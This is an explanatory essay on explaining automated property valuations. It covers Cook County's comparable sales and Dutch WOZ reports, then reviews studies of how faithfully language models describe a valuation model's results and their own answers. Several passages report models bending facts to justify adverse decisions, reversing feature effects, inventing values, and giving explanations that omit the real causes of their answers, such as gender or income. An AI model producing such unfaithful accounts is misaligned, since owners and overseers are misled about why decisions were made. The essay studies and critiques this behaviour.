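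The office considers this an advantage because a characteristic that hardly affects price will seldom appear in the trees' questions and so will seldom lower the score. Its example is a home from 2008 that looks similar to the target but scores only 10 percent, which the office attributes to the difference in age. However, the scores don't match the page's table of leaf values, where the two homes that score 60 percent have the same value as the target in nine and eight of the ten trees, not six. The 2008 home matches in four trees, the same number as four of the other homes. Different leaves could have the same value by coincidence, but that is unlikely to happen this often. The method may still work as the office describes, but this example is weak evidence for it.

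The score also differs from a weight in ways that matter for a letter. It counts all trees equally, although in the demonstration the first tree sets $184,306 and the ninth subtracts $450. It ignores how many sales are in the leaf, so sharing a leaf with two other sales counts the same as sharing one with two thousand. It also doesn't use the sale price, so an office could calculate the same score for a home that has never sold, and that home could score highest without having contributed any price to the model. The score is therefore useful for measuring how similarly the model treats two homes, but it doesn't measure how much one home's price affected the other's value.

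In the documentation for its actual valuation model, the Cook County Assessor's Office calls its comparables "experimental" and bases them only "loosely" on the published method. In *Switch to using fully unweighted significant sales algorithm*, an issue on the project's public code page, jeancochrane described the version in use as ignoring trees that increased the error for training sales, and proposed an unweighted version that seemed to perform better. The two versions could list different sales for the same home even though the model and the home's value had not changed.

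### The Home Value Report

Cook County introduced the method to the public in September 2025 with the Home Value Report, an online page for each home. The launch statement, Cook County Assessor's Office's *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025), describes the page as showing the "top five most significant sales" and the characteristics the model used, about 100 in all, including floor area, age, school district, distance to transit, airport noise and flood risk. The page also has a map and neighbourhood statistics. The report covers single-family homes and buildings with up to six units.

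The office had considered showing owners a SHAP table instead. In her slides *Measuring Impact*, Jardine, the office's chief data officer, calls SHAP values confusing because readers have to understand the baseline. In her example, the table for one home lists minus $49,459 for a floor area of 1,197 square feet, which an owner could read as a penalty for having a house. It also lists plus $40,340 for the day of sale, although the owner may not have sold anything. Three more rows concern the date, and the four total about $45,200. A list of five addresses with prices is much easier to understand.

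Jardine reports an internal test of 113,000 comparables. Their correlation with the predicted value of the home being valued was 0.98, and the median distance between a comparable and that home was 1,501 feet. These are good results for a tool that finds similar homes nearby, but they don't show that the sales influenced the estimate. A simple search for nearby homes with a similar predicted value would also do well on this test. It would be better to change the prices of the top five sales, recalculate the leaf values and measure how far the estimate moves, or to compare the ranking with the exact weights.

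The launch statement nevertheless promises the inputs that "most substantially drove" the value. Even if the five sales have the largest weights, listing them doesn't show the owner whether they carry half of the total weight or 1 percent. The model trains on about 400,000 sales, so the rest could easily outweigh the top five. A letter could accurately say "the model treats these five homes much like yours," but "we based your value on these five sales" would claim more than the method can support.

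The Cook County Assessor's Office warns that analysts may have changed the model's value, and it also states that the report is not the tool it uses to find comparables when it reviews appeals. An owner who appeals may see two lists of sales, one that explains the model's estimate and one that the office uses to judge the appeal. The owner could show that all five sales in the report are poor matches without challenging the evidence behind the office's decision. If a language model drafts the reply and has both lists, it needs to distinguish between them.

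### The Dutch valuation report

Dutch owners also get a list of sales, in a valuation report (*taxatieverslag*) that accompanies the WOZ value. According to Waarderingskamer's *Vraagbaak waardevaststelling* (2026), a question-and-answer handbook for municipalities, the report is meant to state the reasons for the decision. The sold homes are called reference objects. Reports have shown three since 1995, and the new model form has room for five.

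The municipality chooses the sales shown in the valuation report because they are comparable. The Waarderingskamer explains that the valuation model may have used more sold homes, but the report shows the best matches so that owners can compare without being overwhelmed by data. The report is meant to let owners check whether the value is correct and fits the market. This procedure does not require the municipality to find out which sales had the most weight.

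Often the reference sales entered the model and someone also selected them afterwards to support its result. In Zaltbommel, the model multiplies floor area by an average price per square metre from comparable sold homes, so every sale in that average helped to set the value. If the average came from twelve sales with equal weight and the report shows five of them, those five account for about 42 percent of the average. The municipality still picked the five for the reader's benefit, and each of the other seven counts just as much.

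When too few similar homes have sold, the municipality may list unsold homes in the report with their WOZ values. These homes can't have contributed sale prices to the valuation. Their WOZ values also come from mass appraisal, so they can show that the municipality treated similar homes alike, but not that it got the price level right. When the municipality changes a value after an objection, the Waarderingskamer wants the ruling to contain the supporting evidence, which may include additional sales. Those sales may support the new value even if they didn't influence the old one.

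The model form blurs these differences. Waarderingskamer's *Gemoderniseerd model WOZ taxatieverslag woningen* (2026) contains a standard text in which the municipality tells the owner that its computer model compares the home with all homes sold in recent years. The same text introduces the sales on the map as prices the municipality took into account in valuing the home, then calls the five homes "examples". These statements can all be true, but an owner who reads that the municipality carefully analyses the differences between the home and the five sales shown will probably think that those five decided the value. Municipalities may replace this text with their own, so wording from a language model could also appear here.

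The form makes the comparison more faithful by showing each reference home as it was when it sold. A neglected house renovated after the sale keeps its low maintenance score, because that is the condition the buyer paid for. The form also gives each sale price adjusted to the valuation date. It doesn't give a calculation that leads from the five prices to the value of the owner's home, and the Waarderingskamer says it is impossible to specify the difference for each characteristic.

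### What the 2025 reform requires

A regulation from the State Secretary for Finance, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën van 22 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025), replaces the fixed form for these reports with a list of required elements, starting with WOZ values for 2027. These include the reference objects "involved in the valuation", each with its sale date, characteristics on that date, sale price and adjusted price.

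Read literally, this rules out a sale that someone looked up afterwards. In the explanatory notes, the State Secretary goes further and says that the report should in principle name every reference object involved. But there can be very many, and the report should not overwhelm the reader, so if there are more than three, for example, the municipality may list some and mention that the owner can ask for the rest. Article 6b confirms the owner's right to the data on the omitted sales. If only one sold home is a good match, the municipality can list just that one.

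The reform thus covers content, the first of the three parts of faithfulness, but not weight. A municipality whose model used 200 sales can show the three that look most convincing, even if they had the least effect on the value. The notes also suggest that a municipality might do this to persuade owners. The form had already changed in 2009 because research by the Waarderingskamer found that the existing one did not always convince them.

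The State Secretary's principle is that municipalities may decide which characteristics to use in the valuation but must let owners see all of them. The reverse rule, that a report may show only what the municipality used, is much weaker. According to the notes, municipalities may add elements that are relevant to the value, which excludes the energy label and last year's WOZ value. Yet the Waarderingskamer's form of March 2026 offers both as optional parts. It also has an optional page that tells owners that the neighbourhood and location influence the value of their home, then gives the average household size and the distance to a large supermarket. If the valuation model doesn't use the distance to the supermarket, owners may wrongly conclude that it does, even though the page makes no false statement.

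In Waarderingskamer's *Gemoderniseerd WOZ-taxatieverslag woningen* (2025), officials answer questions about the new form, which scores each home from 1 to 5 for energy efficiency, as well as for quality and maintenance. One questioner asked why a municipality without a good indication of a home's energy efficiency would pretend to take it into account. The officials replied that a good estimate of market value has to include energy efficiency, so municipalities need a workable indication, which several service providers were developing. This is a good reason to collect the data, but it describes the market and doesn't explain what the valuation did.

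Another questioner asked more directly whether the energy efficiency score was only for information. The officials answered that most valuation models probably did not use it yet, though they expected this to change soon. They also said the report aims to show all the data used in the valuation, and possibly some additional data that help people trust the value. An owner looking at a row of scores can't tell which were used and which were added. Suppose two neighbours have homes that differ only in energy efficiency, where one scores 2 and the other 4. If the model ignores the score, both homes get the same value, and the first owner may well object that the municipality forgot to deduct something for the draughty windows. The officials gave these answers in September 2025, and some municipalities may have added energy efficiency to their models since. The report could mark the characteristics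 that did not affect the value.

### Should a letter cite convincing sales that had little weight?

There is a good case for citing similar homes that sold nearby, whatever weight they had in the model. Most owners want to know whether the value is right, and these sales are good evidence of that. The sales with the most weight may look odd. In the three-tree example, the office would have to tell the owner of a 1978 home that a much smaller house from 1965 had the most weight and the house next door had none. With boosted trees, it might also have to explain a negative weight, which few owners would find helpful.

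A sale with no weight can be better evidence that the value is right than a sale with a large weight. The model learned from the price of sale A, so we would expect its estimates to fit that price. Sale D had no effect on the forest's estimate, apart from any influence on where the trees split, so it is close to an independent check. The home in sale D sold for €395,000, and the estimate for the owner's home is €350,000, which gives the owner some reason to believe that the value isn't too high.

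The case against citing a sale that didn't affect the estimate is that it misdirects owners who doubt the value. Suppose the letter says that the municipality based the value on sale D. The owner discovers that the house next door had a new kitchen and persuades the municipality to count its price as €375,000. The estimate is still €350,000. If the owner had known about sale A and found that its true price was €270,000, the estimate would have fallen by €10,000. Such errors are a real possibility. Jardine lists errors in recorded characteristics and unusual sales among Cook County's problems, and the office excludes about 7 percent of its sales as statistical outliers. Owners may know things about the remaining sales that the office doesn't, but they can only help correct the estimate if the letter names the sales that influenced it.

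Sales that someone picks after seeing the estimate are also weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose ten similar homes sold for between €320,000 and €410,000. A language model that has to write a convincing letter and can choose from all ten can easily support an estimate of €340,000 with three sales near that price, or an estimate of €390,000 with three others. The independent check works only if the office decides in advance how to choose the sales, for example by taking the three most similar homes within a kilometre, and reports them even when they don't fit the estimate.

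The problem, then, is presenting such a sale as the cause of the value. A letter about the forest's estimate could read: "The model estimated your home at €350,000. The sale at [address of sale A] had the most weight in the calculation, about one third. The sale of the house next door had no weight. We mention it as a check because that house is similar to yours and sold for €395,000."

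## Experiments on language models that describe another model's result

A generated letter can be wrong even when the office gives the language model a correct table of feature contributions. Since 2023, researchers have tested how accurately language models turn feature contributions into text, in fields such as credit and education. They train a prediction model, compute SHAP values for one of its predictions, and prompt a language model with those values to explain the result to a lay reader. Then they compare the explanation with the SHAP values.

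Early studies mostly asked readers for their opinions. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) reported that over 90 percent of surveyed members of the public found explanations written by language models convincing. This shows that the explanations were plausible, but to test whether they were faithful, researchers needed a way to score each one against the table it described.

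### Value, sign and rank accuracy

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed three scores that later studies have kept:

- Value accuracy is the share of stated characteristics, such as a floor area, that match the data.
- Sign accuracy is the share of features whose direction the text reports correctly.
- Rank accuracy is the share of features that the text puts in the right place in the order of importance.

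All three have the same form:

accuracy = Σ<sub>j</sub> δ(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>*) / (n − m)

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the text's answer for feature j, x<sub>j</sub>* is the correct answer, and δ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The text discusses n features, and for m of them it gives no answer that can be scored.

Suppose the table for a home lists three contributions: plus €31,000 for a floor area of 110 square metres, minus €18,000 for construction in 1931, and minus €9,000 for being 900 metres from a park. The letter reads: "The main factor is the period character of your 1931 home, which raises its value. Your floor area of 110 square metres also raises it, while the distance to the nearest park lowers it." Both stated values are correct, so value accuracy is 100 percent, and an owner who checked these facts would find no mistake. Two of the three directions (67 percent) are correct.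 Only the park is ranked correctly, so rank accuracy is 33 percent.

To score many texts, a second language model extracts the features, values, directions and order from each one, and a simple program compares them with the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried this on 60 texts written from scrambled tables, and the method flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that the research team had written by hand, and 7 of those did contain mistakes or unclear statements. So a letter that an official writes from a SHAP table won't always be faithful either.

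The scores measure only agreement with the SHAP table, so they don't reflect objections to SHAP itself, and a text that repeats a misleading table gets 100 percent. Rank accuracy also doesn't measure amounts. The statement "Floor area mattered most" is correct whether floor area contributed ten times as much as the next feature or only €100 more, a difference an owner would want to know.

### Five models explain 400 adverse decisions

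In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used these scores to compare five language models and then groups of people. They started from four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Decision to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s | Bad credit risk | Loan refused |
| Saudi HR | 1,174 private-sector employees | Leaving the company | Promotion refused |
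| Student Performance | 649 Portuguese secondary-school students | Failing the final year | Compulsory remedial classes |
| Law | 20,427 law students | Failing the bar exam | Admission refused |

The last three decisions are hypothetical. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest without protected attributes such as sex, age, race and health, and sampled 100 people with an adverse result. The contributions in these tables are changes in probability, whereas those in a tax letter would be amounts of money.

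The prompt described the dataset and explained what a SHAP value is. It listed the person's characteristics beside the averages or distributions for people with a favourable result, then the predicted probability, the decision threshold, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The language model had to explain in at most 250 words why the decision was made, how each of the three features contributed, and what the person should do next. It had to describe the order and direction of the influences without quoting the SHAP values.

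The table gives the average scores across the four datasets, with the price the researchers paid per million tokens (word fragments) of output.

| Language model | Price | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.50 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | $4.00 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | $0.75 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.30 | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
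| Ministral 14B | $0.10 | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The models had little trouble copying facts. Every model stated at least 90 percent of the feature values correctly on every dataset, and the models almost always stated the predicted probability correctly. Rank accuracy was the lowest of the three scores for every model except GPT-4o mini, which did slightly worse on direction. In 82 percent of the ranking errors, the text named the right three features in the wrong order.

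The percentages are calculated per feature, so they look better than percentages calculated per text would. Based on sign accuracy and three features per text, GPT-4.1 gives about 17 wrong directions in every hundred texts, compared with about 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86 for GPT-4o mini. Swapping two features counts as two ranking errors. If all ranking errors were such swaps, the order would be wrong in about 11 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts and about 41 percent of those from the two small models.

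The researchers checked 100 texts by hand and found that the extracting model had made no errors in 94 of them, so a difference of a percentage point between two models means little. They also used one prompt and generated each text once. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and the tested version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so an office that chooses a newer model may get better results. Van den Bulck and colleagues expect faithfulness to keep improving. But they point out that an institution may prefer to run a small model on its own computers to protect personal data, and the small models were the least faithful.

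### When expectations override the table

Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common error a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP table. In 86 percent of the cases where the text got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, it presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this error with 3 percent of the helpful features, and the two small models made it with 51 to 59 percent.

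These percentages imply that roughly two features in five were helpful. A program that listed every feature as a reason for the rejection would therefore get about 60 percent of the directions right without using the SHAP values, and GPT-4o mini's 71 percent is not far above that.

The researchers traced the errors to two mechanisms. In the first, the language model's assumptions about the world override the data. The clearest example comes from the Saudi employees. Having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for everyone who had it, but GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. That may well be true of employees in general, but the prediction model did not treat these employees that way.

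In the German data, three values sound bad for a loan applicant but counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 80 to 94 percent of cases. In one text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the applicant that the "critical" history had helped and that over 40 percent of approved borrowers had the same label. Expectations also affect the order in which factors are described. GPT-4o mini put checking-account status first wherever it appeared in the table.

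Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2024, when they deliberately altered the tables. They used 20 cases from each of three datasets (German Credit, student results and football matches) and gave the models the four most important features. With the original tables, the four language models reported between 96 and almost 100 percent of the directions correctly, about as well as the human writers. The researchers then reversed every sign and the order of the features, so that a table might show that scoring five goals lowers a team's chance of winning an award. Between 15 and 31 percent of the directions in the text still matched the original, sensible ones, whereas following the altered tables would have reversed nearly all of them. In the student data, the feature that the models most often changed back to its original direction was the number of classes a student had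 previously failed.

Experiments since 2024 show that real tables, and not only artificially reversed ones, can contain enough odd-looking entries to cause trouble. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026), a separate team, report a case from a system trained on about 26,000 loan applications. Their prompt gave a small language model (2.7 billion parameters) the four main drivers of a prediction with their signs, and told it to name at least three of them and avoid numbers. The model's text reversed the signs of three of the four. Pratama and Tseng connect this to instability in the attributions. For example, income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. Instability can't fully explain the error, though, because the prompt included the signs for this applicant. A single case from a model this small shows that the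 failure can happen, but not how often it does.

None of these experiments used letters about property tax, so the following examples of how the mechanism would work there are inferences. Suppose a home is 200 metres from a railway station, and the valuation model subtracts €6,000 for that because nearby homes suffer from noise. The owner objects to a higher assessment. Language models are trained on many texts that say good transport links raise prices, so one could write, "The excellent transport links near your home support the higher value." The home is near the station and the claim is plausible, but the valuation model lowered the value for that proximity. A letter could also open with location, which people commonly regard as the most important thing about a home, when floor area is first in the table.

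An unexpected plus or minus sign may also point to a problem with the valuation. If a second bathroom lowers a home's estimated value, the office may have a data error or a badly calibrated model. An official who sees "minus €4,000" next to the bathroom might investigate, but if the letter says the bathroom raised the value, neither the official who approves it nor the owner has any reason to check.

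Automatic tests for odd-sounding text may not catch this. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model. They rewrote 47 correct-sounding assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. But when language models explained the reversed tables, perplexity did not rise consistently, and for some models it fell. The researchers suggest that the models make even a nonsensical table sound as plausible as they can.

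### When the facts are bent to fit the decision

The second mechanism appears when the data contain no good reason for the decision. In 33 percent of the student cases, all three features in the table lowered the predicted risk of failing, yet the language model had to explain why the student was assigned remedial classes. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B described some of these strengths as weaknesses. Students who had never failed a class were told that their record showed they had "faced challenges in the past".

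These cases probably arise because the researchers set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10 percent risk of failing. A student's risk could be well below the model's baseline and still above that threshold. A faithful explanation would have stated that the main features all counted in the student's favour but did not lower the risk below the threshold.

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. For some Saudi employees, it replaced a characteristic with the most common value among accepted employees, which the prompt included for comparison, and then gave a reason based on that value. In explanations for employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had received few and that this might point to a lack of confidence in their current role.

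A comparison with the 2024 study suggests that asking a model to justify a decision may itself cause errors. On German Credit, which both studies used, a version of Mistral Large got 98.8 percent of the directions right in the 2024 study, and a newer version got 81 percent in the 2026 study. The 2024 sample contained equal numbers of good and bad credit risks, and the prompt asked for an explanation of the prediction, while every text in the 2026 study had to explain a refusal. The studies also differed in the number of features, the length of the text and other details, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. An easy test would be to give the same model the same table with a neutral prompt and with one that asks it to defend the decision.

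A tax office could create the same situation without noticing, though this is again an inference. For example, a small, old home on a busy road might rise from €340,000 to €375,000 because the whole market went up. This year's SHAP table, which uses the average home as its baseline, lists negative amounts for floor area, age and road noise. The market's rise is in the baseline, so the table contains nothing that pushed the value up. A language model asked to explain the increase may then write that period homes are in demand, or that the road gives easy access to the city centre. The office could avoid this by giving the language model the causes of the change in value instead of this year's contributions.

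The substituted facts probably have a counterpart in valuation letters too. If the prompt lists a maintenance score of 4 for the typical home in the neighbourhood next to a score of 2 for the owner's home, the letter might mix up the two and describe the owner's home as well maintained, an error that an owner with a leaking roof would notice.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested another set of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on five datasets. One of their examples, about a student, contains a wrong value, a reversed direction and two features in the wrong order. They focus on correcting such drafts, and their best setup reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90 percent. Martens co-authored this study, the 2024 study and the comparison of five models, and the three share scores and parts of their prompts, so their agreement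 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Who receives the wrong explanations

Van den Bulck and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether some groups get worse explanations than others. They generated each explanation with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one attribute swapped and everything else left the same, for example by describing a woman as a man. If the swap changes the explanation, the stated attribute caused the change. If two groups still get different explanations when the attributes are left out, the difference comes from their other characteristics.

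All 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness were in the three cheaper models, and most disadvantaged women or young employees. For example, GPT-4o mini made the same mistake about work experience for everyone with short experience, which was more common among women and young people. In the sample, 53 percent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 percent of the men. As a result, the text gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37 percent of the women, compared with 70 percent of the men. For employees aged 21 to 30, the figure was 34 percent, and it stayed almost the same (32 percent) when the prompt described them as older.

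Hiding the protected attributes doesn't solve this and can do harm. In one group of 38 Saudi cases, GPT-4o mini replaced a real value with an invented one 6 times when the prompt included the attributes and 20 times when it didn't. The researchers don't explain the difference.

The label itself had more effect on what the texts covered. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts for 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white applicants added that gender and race had played no part in the decision. The figure for non-white applicants fell to 10 percent when the prompt described them as white. The statement was true, but it took up part of the 250 words. Non-white applicants' texts mentioned 14.7 percent of the features outside the top three when race was in the prompt, and 28 percent when it was not. A text can therefore score perfectly on value, sign and rank while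 mentioning fewer of the features.

GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28 percent of students in poor health and to 2 percent of those in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction model had not used health.

Differences in tone were small. On a scale from −1 (only negative words) to 1 (only positive words), GPT-4.1's texts averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls, and describing the girls as boys lowered the average for their texts to 0.36. The word list used to calculate these scores was made for product reviews, and nobody asked readers whether they noticed a difference.

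Only the two most expensive models, with the protected attributes left out, showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the test could have missed smaller differences.

A tax office has little reason to put an owner's sex or race in a prompt, so errors that depend on the home matter more. If a language model tends to describe age as charm, owners in older neighbourhoods will get more false reasons than owners in new ones, even if the prompt contains nothing about the residents. This is also an inference, but an office could test it by comparing error rates between neighbourhoods.

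### House prices

In the experiments above, the language model explains a yes-or-no prediction. A valuation has no threshold, and each feature's contribution to it is an amount of money that a letter can misquote. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) tested a closer case, since one of its four datasets is the set of home sales from Ames, Iowa, that Cook County used to demonstrate its comparables. GPT-4o received a few features with their SHAP values in dollars and wrote, for example, that 2,090 square feet of living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400.

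GPT-4o also graded the texts for accuracy. The researchers first compared its grades with their own on 50 texts. It agreed with them on 48 and missed one of the 16 faulty texts. In the main experiment, they tried three writing styles for the texts about house prices. With the two best-performing prompts, the texts scored 3.73 out of 4 for accuracy in one style and 4 in the other two.

These results are good, but the task was easier. The printed house examples contain only two features each, such as living area and material quality, and each feature affects the price in the direction anybody would expect. The table therefore agrees with the language model's expectations, so these examples can't reveal the first mechanism. The study didn't score the order of importance or test explanations that defend a price against an objection. The same model also wrote and graded the texts, and language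 models tend to favour text from their own family. Van den Bulck and colleagues later avoided this problem by using an extracting model from a different company.

Zytek and colleagues also found that adding handwritten examples to the prompt lowered accuracy scores, which matters for offices that might use their approved letters as examples. Without examples, the same basic prompt averaged 4 out of 4 for accuracy across all datasets. The average fell to 3.29 with one handwritten example and to 3.11 with three or five, though the style came much closer to what the researchers wanted. Part of the drop may be due to grading errors. In one dataset about computer files, the grader failed every text produced with the two best-performing prompts, possibly because the texts called a file "larger" and the grader had no averages to check that against. Examples that GPT-4o had generated and the grader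 had passed worked better. Accuracy was 3.8 with one of these and one handwritten example.

Du, Wang and Peng (2025), in *EXPRESS*, describe an open-source system for Taiwan that estimates house prices with boosted trees, using LightGBM, the same software as Cook County. The system gives a language model the home's characteristics, its estimated price and a list of similar properties, but not the boosted trees' feature contributions. It then prompts the language model to compare the properties feature by feature. The resulting text can correctly describe the home as larger than similar properties, but the language model's input doesn't show whether size raised this estimate by a lot, a little or not at all.

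Du and colleagues do not report testing whether the explanations match the valuation model. The scores in this section require a SHAP table, which their language model never receives. Their system also fills in missing characteristics from similar properties, so an explanation could cite a building age that is really the average age of nearby homes. They present the explanations as a way to comply with the law and let users judge the valuation for themselves.

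*On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) has the language model estimate the house price itself and then list five features as the most important, so there is no separate valuation model to compare its answer with.

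## Experiments on language models that explain their own estimates

When a language model both estimates a price and explains it, researchers have no table of feature contributions to check the explanation against. The model computes the estimate through billions of multiplications, none of which is labeled "floor area". Researchers can still test the explanation by changing the prompt, for example by describing a larger home, and checking whether the estimate changes as the explanation implies.

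Owners who doubt their assessed value may well ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and they will get an explanation of this kind.

### Language models as house appraisers

*On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* tested three language models on pricing 1,000 homes in each of four places: King County in the United States, Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The Barcelona data contain asking prices and the others sale prices. The prompt gave each home's characteristics, address and date of sale, along with the lowest, highest and median price in the data. Twelve versions of the prompt used different combinations of a market report and three or ten example homes with their prices. The version that performed best on average had ten examples, five chosen for being nearby and five for being similar.

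The table gives the average error with that prompt, as a percentage of the actual price.

| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 32% | 18% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 19% | 34% | 18% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 30% | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbours (ten example homes) | 21% | 32% | 26% | 38% |
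| LightGBM without coordinates | 24% | 31% | 19% | 24% |
| LightGBM | 14% | 26% | 16% | 11% |

The two larger language models came fairly close to LightGBM in three of the four places, although they were given only ten local prices at a time and LightGBM trained on thousands. In King County, the best of the twelve prompts (a market report and ten nearby homes) cut GPT-4o mini's error to 14 percent, the same as LightGBM's. In Beijing, where prices changed quickly, all three language models did worse than the nearest-neighbour method. The language models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

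The researchers also asked for a price range that had a 90 percent chance of containing the actual price. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it for 36 percent of the homes in King County and 1 percent of those in Beijing. LightGBM's ranges, which came from a separate statistical procedure, contained it for between 85 and 91 percent. The language model's ranges described the uncertainty in its own estimates, and the researchers could check them against the sales, but they had no such check for the reasons they asked for next.

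### Agreement with another model

The researchers prompted GPT-4o mini to give the price, the range, and then the five features most important to its estimate. They compared its answers with the five features that had the largest average SHAP values in LightGBM. The two lists largely agreed on characteristics of the home itself. LightGBM's list always included the coordinates, but GPT-4o mini's included them only in Barcelona. In Beijing, LightGBM also relied on the date of sale, which GPT-4o mini didn't list.

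The researchers write in their abstract that this agreement confirms the "trustworthiness" of the explanations. But as they correctly note in their methods section, the comparison does not test whether the explanations are faithful, which would take expert assessment or adversarial testing.

Suppose a language model averages the prices of the ten example homes and ignores the home it has to value. When asked for its reasons, it lists floor area, condition and number of bathrooms, because texts about house prices usually mention them. LightGBM ranks the same features highest because it uses them, so the two lists match. But adding 30 square metres to the home raises LightGBM's estimate and leaves the language model's unchanged. The match between the lists shows that the language model's reasons are plausible for the housing market.

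The study shows signs that this gap is real. GPT-4o mini's average error in Beijing was about four times LightGBM's, so the two can't have used their shared features in the same way. The prices of the example homes also clearly influenced GPT-4o mini's estimates, since adding examples made them more accurate. But the prompt limited its choice of five features to a list of the home's own characteristics, so it could not have named the example prices even if they had mattered most. Location may also have affected the estimates through these prices, because some of the examples were chosen for being nearby. If so, GPT-4o mini could have been right to leave the coordinates off its list even though location had a large effect on its estimate.

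The comparison is also too coarse for a letter about one home. LightGBM's ranking is an average over all the test homes, and a list of five feature names doesn't show whether each feature raised or lowered a particular home's estimate, or by how much.

### Changing one fact at a time

A more direct approach is to change a fact in the question and see how the answer changes. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) open *Walk the Talk?* with an example from hiring. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times who was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, with a few words about each one's character and skills. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never mentioned gender.

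To turn this into a score, the researchers have a second language model list the concepts in each question (gender, age and so on) and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the distance between the answers before and after:

effect = average over the changed questions of Σ<sub>y</sub> p′(y) · ln [ p′(y) / p(y) ]

Here p(y) is how often the model gives answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is how often it gives that answer to the changed question. The effect is zero if these frequencies are the same for every answer. For the gender swap, the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

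They compare this with the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, which was 0 percent for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high when the explanations mostly mention concepts with large effects, and negative when they mostly mention those with small effects. Since a question may contain only three or four concepts, the researchers pool information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

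The main experiments used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question.

| Language model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The oldest model scored highest, but the ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. GPT-4o's score for social bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86.

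In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, one of them asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, explaining that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, it frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The situation was no less ambiguous, so the mention of income must have contributed to the refusal. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social status. Income had an effect of 0.64 and appeared in none of the explanations, whereas the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them.

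A medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice also produced the reverse problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. They never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), so a doctor reading them would check the wrong evidence.

The method can underestimate the effects of correlated concepts. If a question gives both a home's floor area and its number of rooms, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both could appear to have little effect. The language model that rewrites the questions also makes mistakes. Neither problem accounts for the results in the nurse and bake sale examples, where the edits were simple and the answers changed a lot.

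### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps somebody predict the model's next answer. An owner uses a letter in much the same way. If the letter gives floor area as the main reason for the value, the owner will expect the value to change when the office corrects the floor area.

The researchers built their questions from seven public datasets. Most asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Eighteen language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers. The researchers paired each question with one about another real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models, acting as observers, then predicted the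 answer for the second record, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain is 6/20, or 30 percent.

Explanations from all eighteen models helped. The gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8 percent on average) and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6.0 percent).

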